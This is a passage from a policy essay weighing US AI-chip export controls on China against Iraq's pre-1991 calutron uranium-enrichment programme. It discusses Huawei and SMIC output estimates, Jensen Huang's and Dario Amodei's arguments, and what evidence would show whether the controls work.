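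Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, went further and compared chips with finished weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that when the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, he called it "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that he thought the United States was many years ahead of China in chipmaking.

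When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared chips to uranium in an April 2026 interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a lousy analogy and said that Nvidia was selling "a chip that they can make themselves". But Iraq could also try to make its own enriched uranium. The important questions were how much it could make and how soon, and the same is true of China's chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison in more detail. It says that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that its value rises gradually with performance, and that nobody can withhold any of its inputs as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. The last point rests partly on the claim that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in few places. Iraq doesn't fit that claim well, because it had nearly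 400 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium. It was short of enriched uranium because enrichment is difficult, much as China is short of advanced chips because they are difficult to make.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both need physical inputs that governments can restrict. They see a bigger difference in how the two are used. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so those two activities are a warning sign. No similar activity separates peaceful from harmful AI, and the same model may help design both medicines and poisons. Private companies also dominate AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

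### A fixed amount or a moving frontier

Iraq needed a fixed amount of material. The roughly 67 grams of uranium-235 its separators collected had almost no military value, but 25 kg would have changed its military position, however many bombs the United States had. In AI, by contrast, a country's advantage depends on how much computing power it has compared with its rivals.

A chip route that falls well short can therefore still be useful. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, but its customers can train and run models on its chips. Iraq had the advantage of a fixed target. If Tarmiya had produced only 3 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, Iraq would have had a significant quantity after about nine years, and the uranium from the first year would have been as good as the uranium from the last.

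Chips lose value as training runs grow and newer chips improve. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, while a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Epoch AI expects the rated performance of Nvidia's best chip to rise from about 7 times that of Huawei's best to about 17.5 times in 2027.

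Some dangerous capabilities are fixed targets too. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software is dangerous even if American labs have a better one. Dwarkesh Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced but was withholding from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Huang replied that China already had more than enough computing power to train such a model, but gave no figures.

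Patel agreed that China could eventually train a model capable of hacking, but argued that having less computing power would delay it, giving American companies time to fix their software. It would also limit how many copies China could run, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

A given AI capability also becomes easier to reach over time, because the computation it needs falls several-fold each year. A significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium still takes about 5,400 units of separative work, as it did in 1981. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a released model avoids the cost of training it. They see no nuclear parallel, because a state with a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material.

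Chip controls mostly delay such capabilities, and the value of the delay depends on how others use it. If software companies use an extra six months to fix the flaws a model could exploit, the model will be less dangerous when it arrives. If nobody can prepare a defence, the controls only postpone the danger.

AI Frontiers argues that AI's value is gradual, with one exception. A future superintelligence might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. A year's delay could then be decisive, even for a country that eventually built the same system. But the article calls superintelligence an unproven concept, so this possibility is a weak basis for judging the routes in use now.

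### Who can cut off the alternative

To stop Iraq's separators with export controls, foreign governments would have had to discover the programme and add its equipment to their control lists, which they did only after the war. SMIC is more vulnerable to export controls because it buys most of its DUV machines from ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government already stops ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

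Hybrid bonding tools are a closer parallel, since most are still uncontrolled. But Iraq could order rough iron castings from ordinary foundries and finish them itself, whereas Huawei needs complete, very precise machines that few companies make. Governments could add those machines to their export control lists and have some hope of enforcing the ban, at least until Chinese toolmakers can supply enough of them.

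Based on the number of suppliers alone, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company. AI Frontiers argues that this concentration is temporary and that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China anyway. These points are compatible, because a ban on goods from a single supplier is effective at first but weakens as smugglers get around it and competitors learn to make the goods.

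Nuclear controls had broader political support than the chip controls have. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies. American attempts to deny the Soviet Union advanced military technology had only limited success, and support for them was uneven. The chip controls are more like those attempts because they target a rival with no reason to cooperate.

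### What outsiders can see

Iraq hid its separators because it had promised not to build a bomb. China has made no comparable promise about AI chips, so Huawei can advertise its plans, as it did when it presented its latest roadmap at an international engineering conference in 2026. Outsiders can compare such plans with the products that follow. They could see, for example, that the Atlas 950 went on sale as a system of 1,024 chips instead of the 8,192 Huawei had announced. Nobody outside Iraq could have made such a comparison for Tarmiya before the war.

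Huawei and SMIC are much less open about yields and stocks of foreign parts. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an estimate that export controls kept SMIC's 7 nm output to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, compared with the hundreds of thousands it had planned. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month to make dies for the Ascend 950, a year's output would be enough for about 7.4 million chips at a 35% yield, but only about 1.5 million at 7%. The evidence about SMIC is consistent with either yield, and the calculation leaves out packaging losses and the memory shortage.

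Even the number of finished chips is disputed. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Inspectors in Iraq could question the staff, but they still overestimated the separators' output because they misunderstood one word. Analysts studying SMIC have to work from teardowns, company accounts and leaks.

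Smuggled parts could also go undetected. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that inspectors could still verify an AI treaty if they concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. China would have to agree to such inspections, whereas Iraq was forced to accept them after losing the Gulf War.

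### A programme that a war cut short

The Gulf War stopped Iraq's programme before anyone could find out whether electromagnetic separation would have given Iraq a bomb. Estimates of when it would have had enough material range from 1992 to 1995 or later. The case therefore cannot show whether a determined state will eventually succeed by a worse method.

The Iraqi case shows that export controls did not stop Iraq from building a large calutron plant, but that after nine years the plant had produced almost nothing useful. American calutrons helped to make a bomb in 1945, but the United States had far greater resources and used partly enriched feed.

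Iraq is a single case that ended early, so two warnings in Hatz's review apply. Toby Ord points out that history does not show what would have happened under other circumstances, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing general lessons from one case.

Advanced chips that SMIC made without EUV are already in phones on sale, so Iraq's example is not needed to show that SMIC can make them. The open questions are how many it can make, at what cost and how quickly. China can also afford to continue for longer than Iraq could. According to The Cipher Brief, an industry association puts Chinese government support for semiconductors at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. Albright estimated that Iraq spent at least $1 billion on enrichment.

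The Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet Union lasted much longer than Iraq's programme, so they are a better guide to how controls hold up over time. The United States and its allies coordinated them through a committee known as CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that expanding the controls weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to depart from them, and that the Soviet Union still gained access to key technologies. They consider the controls on China similarly porous. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo also questions whether the American controls have expanded beyond their original purpose. But a country that can obtain examples of a technology may still be unable to obtain or make it in quantity, and AI requires very large numbers of chips.

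### Do workarounds show that controls have failed?

Huang argues that they do. In his view, China's abundant electricity lets it use more of the older chips, its researchers can make up much of the remaining gap with better algorithms, and the controls "accelerated their chip industry". He also worries that Chinese developers will tailor their open models to Huawei's chips, and that other countries will then buy those chips to run the models.

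Some of Huang's evidence is weak. He describes 7 nm chips as "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, but Huawei's 7 nm-class Ascend 950 has only about half the H100's arithmetic performance. He also says that China has plenty of HBM2 memory, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stock in 2026. Huang has a strong interest in this argument because Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market to the controls, just as Amodei benefits if his Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

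Others without Huang's commercial interest make parts of his case. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the officials who wrote the 2022 rules underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which it calls "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". Lewis argues in *H200* that the United States lost its lead because of earlier controls on satellites and encryption, which did not weaken its opponents. Foreign satellite makers advertised products as free of parts subject to US controls.

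People who think the controls work point to the extra cost of the same chips, because they expect a successful control to force China onto a slower and more expensive route. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and says the controls limit both their performance and the number Huawei can make. Miller, in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, credits six years of restrictions with a commanding American lead in important areas, but is unsure the lead will last.

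DeepSeek's use of the H800 fits both interpretations. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers coped with the chip's slower links by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The workaround worked, and DeepSeek trained a strong model, but the communication tasks tied up 15% of each chip's processing units.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that controls "may buy time, but they cannot stop the tide". A supporter of the controls could accept both statements. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how long the controls delay China, and whether they also shorten that delay by pushing China to replace foreign suppliers sooner.

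### Evidence that would settle it

The amount of computing power China can produce would be better evidence than another Huawei chip made without EUV, which would not decide between the two sides because both expect China to find workarounds. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. If Huawei made 10 million, the controls would have failed to keep advanced computing scarce in China. An output near 1 million would support Epoch AI's account of the shortage. It would not prove that the controls caused all of it, because Chinese memory makers might have found HBM difficult or unprofitable even without the controls.

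Huang's claim that the controls accelerated China's chip industry requires different evidence, because it depends on what China would have done without the controls. The government funding that The Cipher Brief counts began in 2014, five years before the Netherlands barred EUV sales, so China did not need the controls to start trying. The same article reports that China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025. That increase could reflect a push for self-reliance, stockpiling before the next ban, or both.

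A better test would compare equipment that foreign suppliers can't sell to China with equipment they can. If Chinese toolmakers gained market share much faster in the controlled types, allowing for how hard each is to make, that would be good evidence that the controls had sped them up. If they gained at a similar rate in both, China's own industrial policy would be the better explanation.

The H200 sales could have been a more direct test. The newsletter AI Central reports that the American rules required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Yet smuggling cases over the previous two years had shown strong demand for American chips.

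Beijing's refusal weakens the case for Huang's proposed remedy, because permission to sell did not win back the market. It also fits his warning that the controls had already turned China towards its own suppliers, but Beijing might have made the same choice without them. We would know more about what the companies prefer if both governments let them buy freely. If most still chose Huawei, that would support Huang's claim that Chinese chips are good enough. If they bought as many Nvidia chips as they could get, that would show that the controls had been denying them chips they could not yet replace.
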